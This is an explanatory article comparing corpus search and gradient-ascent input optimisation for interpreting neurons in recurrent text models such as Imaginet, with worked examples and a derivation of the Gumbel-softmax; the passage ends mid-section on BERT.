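# Corpus search and gradient ascent as ways to visualise neurons in recurrent text models

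## Neurons in recurrent text models and the search for what activates them

A recurrent neural network reads text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is the network's only memory of earlier tokens. Each number in it is a neuron, or unit, and its value at a given token of an input is the neuron's activation. Training does not label the neurons, so a network with a thousand of them may predict the next word well even though nobody knows what any single one responds to.

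One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to look for the inputs that activate it most. Neuroscientists study brain cells this way, looking for a cell's "preferred stimuli", the ones that make it fire strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents the search for a neuron's best input as the same method applied to artificial networks. For a text network, the stimulus is a string of words. Corpus search runs real text through the network and keeps the passages with the highest activation. Gradient ascent, also known as activation maximization, starts from an arbitrary input and changes it step by step in the direction that raises the activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. It usually reaches higher activations than corpus search, but it tends to produce word strings that nobody would write.

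### From words to a hidden state

A network computes with numbers, so each word is first represented as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per word in the vocabulary, all of them zero except a single 1. If the vocabulary were just "a", "dog" and "runs", the one-hot vector for "dog" would be (0, 1, 0). Multiplying this vector by a matrix M picks out the row containing the word's embedding, a vector that the network learns for each word and feeds into the recurrent layer. For a passage of T tokens and a vocabulary of V words, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, write this as E = XM, where X stacks the T one-hot vectors and E holds the T embeddings. A researcher can try to optimise either X or E.

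The simplest recurrent networks overwrite the hidden state at every step with a new value computed from the current embedding and the previous state, which makes it hard for them to hold on to anything. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a design from *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), blends old and new instead. In the form that Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give, the update is

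h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ c_t

where h_t is the hidden state after token t, c_t is a vector of candidate values, z_t is the update gate, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gate and the candidate come from the embedding e_t of the current token and the previous state:

z_t = σ(W_z e_t + U_z h_(t−1))

r_t = σ(W_r e_t + U_r h_(t−1))

c_t = tanh(W e_t + U(r_t ⊙ h_(t−1)))

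The W and U matrices are learned weights. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. Where the reset gate vector r_t is close to 0, the previous state has almost no effect on the candidate, as if the current token were the first.

If a neuron's activation is 0.8 and its candidate value is −0.5, an update gate of 0.1 makes its next activation 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67, so the neuron mostly keeps its old value. With a gate of 0.9 the result is −0.37, and little of the old value remains. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares the update gate to a mixing valve for hot and cold water. Each neuron has its own gate value at each token, which depends on the text so far, so the same word can change a neuron's activation a lot in one sentence and hardly at all in another. At every step, the contribution of earlier values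 is multiplied by 1 − z_t. Because the state starts at zero and every update is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, every neuron in a GRU of this form stays within that range.

Readers who go to the original papers may find the gate defined the other way round. In *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), z_t multiplies the old state and 1 − z_t multiplies the candidate, so a high gate value means "keep".

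The other common gated design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), stores its memory in a separate cell and has independent gates for forgetting old content and adding new content. An output gate controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives, whereas a GRU passes on its whole state. "The neuron" in an LSTM can therefore mean either the cell value or the gated output.

### One maximisation, two search spaces

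Let f(x) be the activation of a chosen neuron after the network has read the input x. Both methods search for the x that makes f(x) as large as possible, but over different sets of inputs.

Corpus search takes the maximum over a finite set C of real passages. Nothing about f needs to be smooth, since the researcher only evaluates it on each passage and sorts the results. Gradient ascent takes the maximum over a continuous space, for instance all possible values of the embedding matrix E. It needs the derivative of f with respect to the input, and it repeats the step

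x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where η is a small step size. Training a network uses the same machinery with the roles exchanged: there the input stays fixed and the weights move. The rule has hardly changed since researchers first applied it to deep networks, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still states it in this form.

For passages of a fixed length, read from the same starting state, these spaces are nested. Every passage in the corpus is a word string, and every word string is a point in the continuous space. So the highest activation in the corpus cannot exceed the highest over all word strings, and that cannot exceed the highest over the continuous space. This ordering holds only for the true maxima. Gradient ascent on a function like f, which may have many separate peaks, is guaranteed to find only a local maximum, and from a bad starting point it could reach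 a lower activation than a good sentence from the corpus. The point it reaches may also correspond to no words, and turning it into words can lose much of the activation gained.

### Origins in research on images

Both methods come from work on image networks, and Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) discussed them together in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They first considered picking the training or test images that most activated a unit, but saw difficulties in deciding how many images to keep, how to combine them, and which part of an image was responsible. They then noted that the search need not be limited to existing images, and treated the task as optimisation. Their procedure started with random pixels, adjusted them along the gradient of the unit's activation, and after each step rescaled the image to the average norm (overall magnitude) of the images in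 the dataset. Without a limit of this kind, an optimiser can increase the activation of many units simply by increasing the input's norm.

Erhan and his co-authors worked with small images, either handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or patches of natural images of 12 × 12 pixels. They ran the optimisation from nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This suggests that local maxima were not a serious problem, but only for those networks and that kind of data.

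In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to a large image classifier with 1,000 classes. Starting from an image of zeros, they maximised the raw score of a class minus a penalty on the sum of the squared pixel values. They chose the raw score because the classifier turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which makes them positive and forces them to sum to one. The probability of "dog" can therefore rise because the scores of other classes fall. When they maximised the probability instead, the pictures were less distinct.

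The method of searching real images for those that activate a unit developed in parallel. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, ran about 200,000 images through two networks and collected the ones that activated each unit most. They showed crowd workers the top 60 for a unit, cropped to the regions that mattered, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit it. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images, and the rest did not. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, adapted the procedure to text and named their version "top K contexts" after it.

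### Why words cannot be nudged

Corpus search works on text in the same way as on images, but gradient ascent does not carry over directly because words are discrete. A gradient gives the direction for a small change to the input. In an image, a pixel's brightness can go from 0.50 to 0.51, and the result is still an image that looks almost identical to the original. Thousands of these changes add up to a new picture, with an image at every stage. A vocabulary does not allow such small changes, since there is no word one hundredth of the way from "dog" to "cat".

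Gradient ascent can instead adjust the embeddings, which are vectors of real numbers. This finds vectors with a high activation, but nothing keeps them near the embeddings of actual words. When Poerner and colleagues tried this, the average cosine between an optimised vector and the closest real-word embedding was 0.24. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular, so the optimised vectors were far from every word in the network's vocabulary. A researcher can print the nearest word for each position, but the resulting string is a different input with a different activation.

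The same problem arises when optimising X, the matrix of one-hot vectors. If its entries can vary freely, some become very large or negative. A softmax over the vocabulary prevents this but allows mixtures, such as 60% "dog" and 40% "runs", which never occurred in training. The Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable approximation to sampling one word at random, gradually moves these mixtures towards a single word.

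Even an optimised input made entirely of real words can be unnatural, because f(x) contains no term for grammar or plausibility. Corpus sentences are grammatical and plausible because people wrote them, whereas an optimiser keeps an article or a verb only if it raises the activation. One string that Poerner and colleagues obtained is "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (the misspelling comes from the model's vocabulary). The food theme is clear, but nobody would write this string as a caption.

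Image researchers met a mild version of this problem. Erhan and his co-authors did not force their optimised pixels to stay within the range of real ones, and got worse results when they tried. They accepted this because they wanted a pattern that characterised the unit, not a realistic digit. The compromise is harder to accept with text, because an out-of-range pixel still displays as a shade of grey, whereas an out-of-range embedding cannot be displayed at all.

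### Imaginet

Researchers have tried both methods on a recurrent model called Imaginet. Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi (2015) built it in *Learning language through pictures* to study how a system might learn word meanings from descriptions of scenes. Imaginet consists of two GRU networks, the textual and visual pathways, which share one table of word embeddings and read the same image caption in parallel. The textual pathway predicts the next word after every token. The visual pathway predicts only once, at the end of the caption, using its final hidden state. Its target is a vector of 4,096 numbers that describes the picture and comes from an image classifier. Each pathway has 1,024 hidden units, and the embeddings have 1,024 dimensions.

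Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors,

L = α L_text + (1 − α) L_image

with α at 0.1 in the full model. The design suits comparisons, since the two pathways have the same architecture, captions and embeddings and differ in what they must predict. The visual pathway is also more than a detector of keywords. When Chrupała and his co-authors scrambled the word order of captions, the model retrieved the matching image less often, even in a variant that had no word-prediction task at all.

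Kádár and his co-authors later replaced the squared error on the image vector with cosine distance and standardised the image vectors. Poerner and colleagues re-implemented the model and trained it on 566,435 captions from MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. They used tanh for the hidden units, which allows negative values, whereas the units in the 2015 original ranged from 0 to 5. Raw activations from the different versions are therefore not comparable.

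The captions also show roughly how much the two search spaces differ in size. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in the journal version of their paper, counted about 260,000 words in the captions of 5,000 images. With five captions per image, that is roughly ten words per caption. At that rate, 566,435 captions contain fewer than six million five-word windows, including repeats. A vocabulary of, say, 10,000 words allows 10^20 five-word strings, though most of them are gibberish.

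### Hidden units and output units

The word "neuron" covers two different things in work on Imaginet. A hidden unit is one coordinate of h_t. An output unit, which Poerner and colleagues call a unit of the projection layer, is one of the numbers that the network computes from the hidden state as its prediction. In the textual pathway there is one output unit per vocabulary word, with the score

s_w = L_w1 h_1 + L_w2 h_2 + … + L_w1024 h_1024

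where the L values are learned weights for the word w. A softmax then turns all the scores into probabilities. Poerner and colleagues maximise the score itself, in line with the choice that Simonyan and colleagues made for image classes.

Each output unit of the textual pathway therefore has a label. For the "umbrella" unit, the top hit from Poerner and colleagues' corpus is "a woman sitting under an", and a reader can judge at once whether that result makes sense. Hidden units have no such label, and neither do the output units of the visual pathway, each of which stands for one dimension of another network's description of an image.

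Output scores also leave more room than hidden units for one search method to outperform another. A tanh hidden unit cannot exceed 1, and many inputs may bring it close to that limit, where a better input barely raises the activation. This is called saturation. An output score has a far higher limit because it is the sum of 1,024 weighted activations. It would reach that limit only if every hidden unit were at 1 or −1, matching the sign of its weight, which probably no input can achieve. Erhan and colleagues had avoided saturation for hidden units in image networks by maximising the sum that enters the unit, before the squashing function.

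Poerner and colleagues (2018) optimised 160 randomly chosen output neurons one at a time. In the hidden layer, they judged a single unit too easy a target, so they clustered units whose activations rise and fall together and maximised the average activation of each group. Kádár and his co-authors (2016) instead listed top contexts for individual hidden units and did not apply the procedure to output units. The two papers' hidden-layer results therefore concern different targets.

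## The case for searching real text

Corpus search requires a trained network, a collection of text and a way to record activations. Kádár and colleagues describe the procedure for recurrent text networks in their 2016 preprint. Anyone who knows the language can read the excerpts that activate a neuron most and suggest what they have in common.

### The top-K contexts procedure

The procedure has four steps:

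1. Feed each sentence of the corpus to the network one token at a time.
2. After every token, store the whole hidden state. For a network with d units and a corpus of n tokens, this gives a matrix M with d rows and n columns, in which M_it is the activation of unit i at token t.
3. Sort each row from the highest activation to the lowest.
4. For the first K entries of a row, look up the token and the words before it. These are the unit's top-K contexts.

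The sorting step assumes that a high activation indicates importance, as Kádár and his co-authors state openly. The same steps work for simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, and a network with several layers gets one matrix per layer. The researchers expected trouble only with bidirectional networks, in which a second recurrent layer reads the sentence backwards. In that layer, a token's context is the text after it in reverse order, which is hard to interpret linguistically.

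The matrix grows with the corpus. For 1,024 units and the 260,000 words of captions in the journal version, it holds about 266 million numbers, which take up a manageable one gigabyte or so at four bytes each. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network of 4,096 units on 38 billion bytes of product reviews, one byte at a time. Storing every activation for that corpus would take about 620 terabytes.

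To avoid this problem, the program keeps a running list for each unit of only the K highest activations so far, each with its sentence number and token position. At each new token, the program compares the unit's activation with the lowest one on the list and replaces that entry if the new value is higher. At the end of the corpus, the list holds the same entries that sorting the full row would have put first, apart from ties. With K = 20 and 1,024 units, the lists hold 20,480 entries in total, however long the corpus is.

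Replacements are also rare. If the tokens came in random order, token number t would enter the list with probability K/t once the list is full. The expected number of entries over the whole corpus is therefore about

K (1 + ln(n/K))

which is around 210 for K = 20 and n = 260,000. For nearly every token, the program makes one comparison per unit and moves on.

### Choices that change the list

The procedure ranks token positions, so a sentence gets onto the list through its single highest activation. A researcher who wants to rank whole sentences could use the mean activation instead, or the activation after the last token. The choice can reorder the results completely. The following numbers are invented, for an imaginary neuron that responds to food:

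| Sentence | Activation after each token | Peak | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog eats pizza | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| a bowl of soup on a table | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| noodles with broccoli and carrots | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Peak activation gives the order pizza, soup, noodles; mean activation gives noodles, soup, pizza; and the last value gives pizza, noodles, soup. The peak suits a neuron that reacts to one word, though it favours long sentences, whose extra tokens give more chances of a high value. The mean favours sentences about food throughout, and an irrelevant opening lowers a sentence's score. There is an argument for using the last value for Imaginet's visual pathway, because that pathway predicts from the final hidden state alone.

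Another choice is how to rank negative activations. A neuron at −1 can affect the rest of the network as much as one at 1, since the network multiplies both by learned weights. For this reason, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, ranked inputs by absolute value. But a list ranked this way can mix two opposite kinds of text. One neuron in Radford and colleagues' network takes positive values in favourable reviews and negative values in hostile ones, so its top entries by absolute value could include both, with nothing obvious in common except strong feeling. Separate lists for the highest and lowest values avoid this confusion. This choice did not apply to the original Imaginet, whose units ranged from 0 to 5.

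The length of the printed context also matters, although it doesn't affect the ranking. A neuron's activation depends on all the text since the start of the sentence, so a reader who sees only three words may miss what caused it. Kádár and his co-authors printed three-word contexts, then looked at five-word ones for some units. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez, whose network reads single characters, printed up to 13 characters before the peak. To check that the printed words account for the whole activation, a researcher would have to run the network on those words alone, which may well change the value.

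Finally, raw lists contain near-duplicates. The five contexts that Kádár and his co-authors print for one unit include "two teddy bears" and "three teddy bears", and the list for another unit includes "vegetables on a" twice. Some entries look like successive positions in a single caption, such as "group of men" and "of men behind". Five entries of this kind are weaker evidence than five unrelated captions. The simplest remedy is to keep only the highest-scoring position in each sentence. A stricter one is to drop any context that shares most of its words with a higher-ranked entry. Filtering after the search requires a larger initial K, or too few contexts may remain.

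### What the lists showed in Imaginet

Kádár and colleagues applied the procedure to both pathways of Imaginet, using captions not seen in training. One hidden unit of the visual pathway responded to home electronics. All of its top 20 three-word contexts contained a related word, including "cords and cables" and "camera parts and". The five-word contexts fit the theme slightly less consistently. "Cell phone calculator and gum" fits, but "such as beads and cords" seems to describe craft supplies and may be there only because of the word "cords".

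A unit in the textual pathway responded to a more specific pattern, a vehicle followed by a verb of transport. Its contexts included "other cars driving", "engine car traveling" and "watches cars racing". Another, "with passengers driving", contains no vehicle, though one may appear just outside the three printed words. The unit combines a topic with a grammatical pattern, so a list of vehicles or a list of verbs would not describe it. This combination is plausible for a network that has to predict the next word, because a caption is likely to continue with "down" or "on" after "cars driving". Other textual units responded to equally narrow patterns, such as animals poking their heads out, as in "a dog sticking its head".

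The researchers chose these examples because they were interesting. To find units with a grammatical function more systematically, they trained a classifier for each pathway to predict the current word's dependency label, which is its grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or possessive. The classifier received the hidden state as well as the current word and the words just before it, in runs of up to four, so a unit could get a large weight only if it added information that the words alone did not supply. For each label, they took the five units with the largest weights and read their top contexts.

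In the textual pathway, a unit for possessives had contexts that ended in "his", "her" and "their", and a unit for numerals had contexts such as "holding two" and "group of three". A third unit helped to predict objects of prepositions. Kádár and his co-authors report that all of its top 20 contexts consist of a preposition, a determiner and an object related to the outdoors, as in "on a grass". Yet one of the four examples they print is "a table covered", which does not fit, so a short label for a unit can easily make its contexts seem more uniform than they are. They also found units whose activation stays high for several words, so the peak may come some way after its cause.

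#### Comparing the two pathways with mutual information

The two pathways have different tasks, and Kádár and his co-authors expected this to show in their units. The visual pathway should respond more to topics and the textual pathway more to grammar. A handful of lists cannot settle such a question, so they measured the mutual information between a unit's activation and its context:

I(A; C) = Σ_a Σ_c p(a, c) log [ p(a, c) / (p(a) p(c)) ]

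Here A is the unit's activation, sorted into 20 bins that each hold 5% of the tokens, and C is the context at the same token. There are six types of context: the last one, two or three words, or the dependency labels of those words. Mutual information is zero if the context gives no information about the bin, and with 20 equal bins it cannot exceed log 20, or about 3.0. Suppose that possessives make up 5% of the tokens and that a unit is in its top bin at each of them and nowhere else. That combination alone contributes 0.05 × log(0.05 / (0.05 × 0.05)), or about 0.15.

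For each type of context, they took the median score over all units in each pathway and computed the logarithm of the textual-to-visual ratio. To estimate chance variation, they repeated the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of the data (bootstrap replicates). The ratio was much higher for dependency labels than for words, and the two sets of bootstrap results did not overlap. Compared with the visual units, then, the textual units are tied more closely to grammar than to particular words.

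The raw scores for words and labels cannot be compared directly. There are many more possible word triples than label triples, and a word triple that occurs once in the corpus determines its own bin, which inflates the score. Taking the ratio between pathways should remove much of this distortion, because both process the same captions.

In the 2017 journal version, Kádár and colleagues added a language model with no image task or shared embeddings. Its scores were close to the textual pathway's, and this time the bootstrap results for words and labels overlapped. The grammatical leaning therefore seems to come from predicting the next word rather than from training on two tasks at once.

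They also used the scores to choose which units to examine. In each of the three networks, they picked the unit with the highest mutual information for triples of dependency labels and listed its top five contexts. All three units seemed to respond to a similar construction, a person or animal with a participle or prepositional phrase attached, such as "man carrying", though only two of the five contexts clearly matched in the visual pathway. Selecting units by a score over all tokens makes cherry-picking harder and takes into account the full range of activations, whereas a top-K list includes only the highest.

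### A network that reads characters

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez studied whether a network that reads single characters learns about words and their parts, although it isn't given word boundaries. They trained a one-layer LSTM with 256 units on the first seven million characters of English Wikipedia. Then they fed the training text back in, recorded every unit's activation after every character, and kept the five strongest triggers for each unit.

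About 40 units, or roughly one in six, had a pattern recognisable by eye. The paper describes three of them. One peaks where an ending such as "-ation" or "-ction" is likely to follow, for instance after "concentra", "accommoda" and "introdu". Another, called the punctuation unit, peaks at closing punctuation marks. But in all five contexts given for it, the mark comes directly after a year, as in "in 1921.". From those lines alone, a reader could just as well conclude that the unit responds to the end of a date.

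They call the third unit the word unit. In a plot of its activation over running text, the peaks often coincide with the ends of words, including short ones. The activation also peaks inside words wherever a shorter word has just been completed, rising after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly". This suggests that the unit responds more broadly than a reader might guess from its top five contexts alone. Those end in "predictions", "relativism", "contributions", "contract" and "connections", which might suggest a unit that responds to long abstract words.

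Kementchedjhieva and Lopez also considered whether the unit simply predicts a space, since a space usually follows the end of a word. Over the whole training set, the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability that the network gave to a space as the next character was only 0.08. In their plot, the activation also did not peak at a closing bracket, even though a space is likely to follow one. They concluded that the unit more likely marks the end of a familiar string of letters. The low correlation is good evidence that the unit does not simply predict a space, but it does not establish their interpretation, which rests mainly on a plot of one partial sentence.

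In a further experiment that supports this, they trained a second model to split words into meaningful parts using what the network had learned. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. The model scored 68.9 on boundaries where the first part could stand as a word, as in "drink+ing", but only 27.6 where it could not, as in "dis+like". The network had evidently learned a good deal about where words can end, though this test used all of its units and does not isolate the one in question.

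### Units that came from other kinds of search

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) presented several of the best-known interpretable units in recurrent text models, which they did not find by sorting activations. They trained character-level LSTMs on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel source code, then printed passages of text with each character coloured by the value of one memory cell, from red for −1 to blue for 1. Some cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments in the code, or inside the brackets after an "if". The value of another cell rose with the depth of indentation. The paper gives no procedure for finding these cells and no count of them.

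Colouring can show patterns that a ranked list misses. One of their cells has a high activation at the start of a line, which falls slowly with every character until the next line break. This makes the cell useful for predicting line breaks, which come about every 70 characters in their copy of *War and Peace*. A sorted search would return the characters at the start of lines, and a reader might call the cell a detector of new lines. The list would not show the gradual fall that makes the cell a counter.

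*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presented an interactive tool that searches a corpus starting from a phrase, not a unit. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool collects the set S1 of units whose activation stays at or above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require that these units be below the threshold on the word before or after. For other stretches of text, the tool forms the corresponding set S2. It ranks the stretches by the number of units in both sets, |S1 ∩ S2|, breaks ties in favour of those with fewer additional active units, and shows the user the top 50.

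They first tried the tool on an artificial language of nested brackets, where the right answer was known. When they marked a phrase at the fourth level of nesting, the units they selected seemed to pick out other phrases at that level. With a network trained on newspaper text, marking "a very marked improvement" brought up only noun phrases, which began with different words, and marking "has invited" brought up verb phrases. As a check outside the tool, they computed the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus, and found that these sets largely separated the two types.

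Strobelt and colleagues were less optimistic about interpreting individual units. In text they could rarely do so, except with units for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They had more success with a network trained on the chords of rock and pop songs, in which single units switched on at the start of a standard progression and off at its end. They attribute this to the more regular structure of music. Captions are also more repetitive than newspaper articles, which may help to explain why Kádár and his co-authors could name so many units in Imaginet. The studies used no common standard for what counts as interpretable, so these impressions are hard to compare.

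Radford and colleagues found their "sentiment neuron" through a classifier. After training a network to predict the next byte of Amazon reviews, they ran labelled reviews through it and used the final values of its 4,096 memory cells as features for predicting whether a review was positive. The classifier had an L1 penalty, which penalises each weight in proportion to its absolute size and so pushes most weights to zero. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that the researchers then found one unit carrying almost all of the information about sentiment.

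On a set of film reviews, a simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. The researchers then coloured real reviews character by character to see how the unit's value changed. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" and the ends of sentences caused large shifts. They also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews, which mostly came out positive or negative to match. Unlike a list of the contexts where the unit is most active, this intervention provides evidence that the network uses the unit.

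Corpus search might have found the same unit, since its highest values should occur in glowing reviews, but somebody would have had to read the lists for thousands of units to notice it. The classifier identified the unit directly, but it needed labelled data for a concept that the researchers already had in mind. Corpus search needs no labels, so it can also reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for, such as a vehicle followed by a verb of transport.

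### Why advocates prefer real text

The simplest argument for searching real text is that people can read the results. A researcher who sees "cords and cables" and "camera parts and" forms a hypothesis within seconds. An optimised string, such as Poerner and colleagues' run of food words, doesn't show what kind of sentence normally activates the neuron. Such a string could hardly have revealed the unit for possessives either, because the pattern there is grammatical.

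Real text also stays close to what the network learned from. Each activation on the list is a value that the neuron reaches on a sentence somebody wrote, under the conditions in which people use the network. Researchers therefore need not check whether a hit is an artefact of the search, as they must with an optimised input. However, the results apply only to the kinds of text in the corpus, and a collection of captions gives little evidence of how a neuron behaves on legal contracts.

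Corpus search also shows the text around each hit. Erhan and colleagues had objected that a list of images does not show which part of each image causes the activation. The objection is weaker for text, because in a network that reads from left to right, only the token where the activation peaks and those before it can have contributed to the peak. This does not show which of the earlier words mattered, but the researcher can delete or replace one, run the sentence again and see whether the activation falls.

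The hits are normal sentences, so existing tools for analysing language work on them. The mutual-information comparison depended on a parser to label the grammar of every caption, and a parser would be of little use on a string of food words with no verb. Researchers can also measure how often a pattern occurs in real text and check whether the neuron responds every time. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez relied on this when they compared their word unit with the probability of a space over millions of characters.

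Corpus search also has practical advantages. It needs no gradients, so it works on any network whose activations a researcher can record, and a single pass through the corpus covers every neuron. Gradient ascent requires a starting point, a step size, a number of steps and some way of turning vectors back into text, and a bad setting can make a neuron look meaningless when only the optimiser has failed. Corpus search has settings too, but they are easy to state, and the search has no random element, so anyone with the same network, text and settings can reproduce the lists exactly.

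## The case for optimising the input

Corpus search cannot return a passage that is missing from the corpus. Nguyen and colleagues raise this objection for images, arguing that there are so many possible images that the most informative ones for a neuron may not exist in any dataset. The same holds for text. An optimiser can go beyond the corpus because it builds its own inputs.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) give some of the best examples in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*. They studied Pythia-12B, which is a transformer rather than a recurrent model, so each token has direct access to the earlier ones. One of its neurons reacts strongly to phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example", "i.e." and "eg". They found by optimising inputs that it also reacts to the misspelling "exmaple". People do make this mistake, but a researcher would have to scan a large dataset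 to find it.

Optimisation can also combine triggers that people rarely put together. The same neuron reacted strongly to "ie for example" and "example f.ie.", so Thompson and colleagues think it responds to several phrases and that their effects add up. A writer normally picks one of these phrases, so a corpus would contain the combination only by accident. Poerner and colleagues had a similar worry about topics that seldom share a caption, such as food and sport.

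Optimising the input can also partly separate the causes of a neuron's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. If most French passages in a corpus are about cooking, a neuron's top contexts may not show whether it responds to French or to cooking. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, use this kind of case to argue for optimisation, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* makes the general claim that optimisation separates causes from correlates. Optimisation favours French words only if they raise the activation, but irrelevant words from a random start can remain because nothing pushes them out.

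Finally, the researcher can change what the optimiser maximises. The target can be a group of neurons, or an activation combined with a ban on certain words. When Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts that would make Pythia predict a particular word, the optimiser often repeated that word, so they rejected every prompt that contained it. One prompt that made "dog" the model's most likely next token was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your".

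All of this depends on getting real words out of a procedure that works on continuous numbers, and the early methods struggled with that.

### Four ways to relax a word

Poerner and colleagues tried four versions of gradient ascent on Imaginet, each of which repairs a defect in the one before. The simplest treats the embeddings as Simonyan and colleagues treated pixels:

argmax_E f(E)

The optimised vectors are far from real words, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24, so replacing each with its nearest word changes the input drastically.

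The second version optimises the word matrix X instead, which has one row per position:

argmax_X f(XM)

By the chain rule, the gradient is

∂f/∂X = (∂f/∂E) Mᵀ

The gradient entry for each word and position is the dot product of the word's embedding with the uphill direction at that position. Each step therefore raises the weight of words whose embeddings point uphill and lowers the weight of those that point downhill. At the end, the program picks the word with the largest weight at each position, so it no longer needs a nearest-neighbour search.

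The weights are unconstrained, however, so a row might end up as 6 times "pizza" minus 4 times "dog". If the embeddings span the whole embedding space, as they normally do when there are many more words than dimensions, this version can produce every vector that the first one could. It changes how the program converts the result back to words but does not keep the input realistic.

A softmax deals with the extreme values. The third version is

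argmax_X f(PM), with p_t = softmax(x_t)

where p_t is row t of P. The network now receives a weighted average of real embeddings. But the best average may be spread over many words. Suppose that the ascent ends with 0.4 for "pizza", 0.35 for "sandwich" and 0.25 for "calzone". The program reads off "pizza" and drops 60% of what the network received, and "pizza" alone may activate the neuron much less.

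The fourth version adds random noise g_t and a temperature τ:

p_t^gbl = softmax((log p_t + g_t) / τ)

This is the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) developed in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* for training networks that make random discrete choices. Another group developed it independently the same year. A low temperature alone would always concentrate the weight on the most probable word. Adding noise lets other words be selected too, each in proportion to its probability.

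#### Why Gumbel noise gives the right proportions

For each word v, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and set g_v = −log(−log u). The probability that g_v is at most x is then exp(−e^(−x)), which defines the Gumbel distribution. Now add the noise to the log probability to get a score, s_v = log p_v + g_v. It follows that

P(s_v ≤ s) = exp(−p_v e^(−s))

Word i wins if its score is higher than all the others. Given that s_i = s, the probability that every other word scores lower is the product of these terms over the other words. Their probabilities sum to 1 − p_i, so the product is exp(−(1 − p_i) e^(−s)). The density of s_i is p_i e^(−s) exp(−p_i e^(−s)). Multiplying the two and integrating over s gives

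P(word i wins) = p_i ∫ e^(−s) exp(−e^(−s)) ds = p_i

since the integrand is the Gumbel density, which integrates to 1. Picking the highest noisy score is therefore an exact way to draw a word at random according to its probability.

Picking a maximum has no useful gradient because a small change in the probabilities usually doesn't change which word is picked. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the pick with a softmax over the noisy scores divided by the temperature τ. As τ approaches 0, the result approaches a one-hot vector for the word with the highest noisy score.

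Here is one step for a vocabulary of three words, with noise that corresponds to draws of about 0.40, 0.67 and 0.29 for u:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Log probability | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Noisy score | −0.59 | −0.30 | −1.81 |
| Output at temperature 1 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Output at temperature 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

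At temperature 1, the exponentials of the noisy scores are 0.55, 0.74 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum of 1.45 gives the output. At temperature 0.1, the program first multiplies the scores by ten, and the second word gets nearly all the weight. Without noise, this temperature would give about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00 at every step. With fresh noise each time, the second word gets the most weight in about 30% of steps, so the ascent also takes into account how the neuron responds to that word.

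Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the temperature. A low temperature gives samples that are close to one-hot but gradients that vary widely from one draw to the next, while a high temperature gives steadier gradients but blended samples. They usually started with a high temperature and lowered it gradually (annealing). In one experiment they used τ = max(0.5, e^(−rt)) at training step t. With r at 0.0001, one of the values they tried, the temperature reaches its floor of 0.5 after about 6,900 steps. At that floor, the noisy scores in the table would still give a blend of 0.35, 0.62 and 0.03.

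Poerner and colleagues also gradually lowered the temperature and took the largest entry in each row of X at the end. Of the four versions, only this one reached higher activations than corpus search.

### Why the method failed on BERT

In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) applied the Gumbel-softmax to BERT, a transformer that reads the whole sentence at once. They started the ascent from one of the ten sentences in a corpus that activated the neuron most. The optimiser could change the words, so it should have been able to improve on that sentence.

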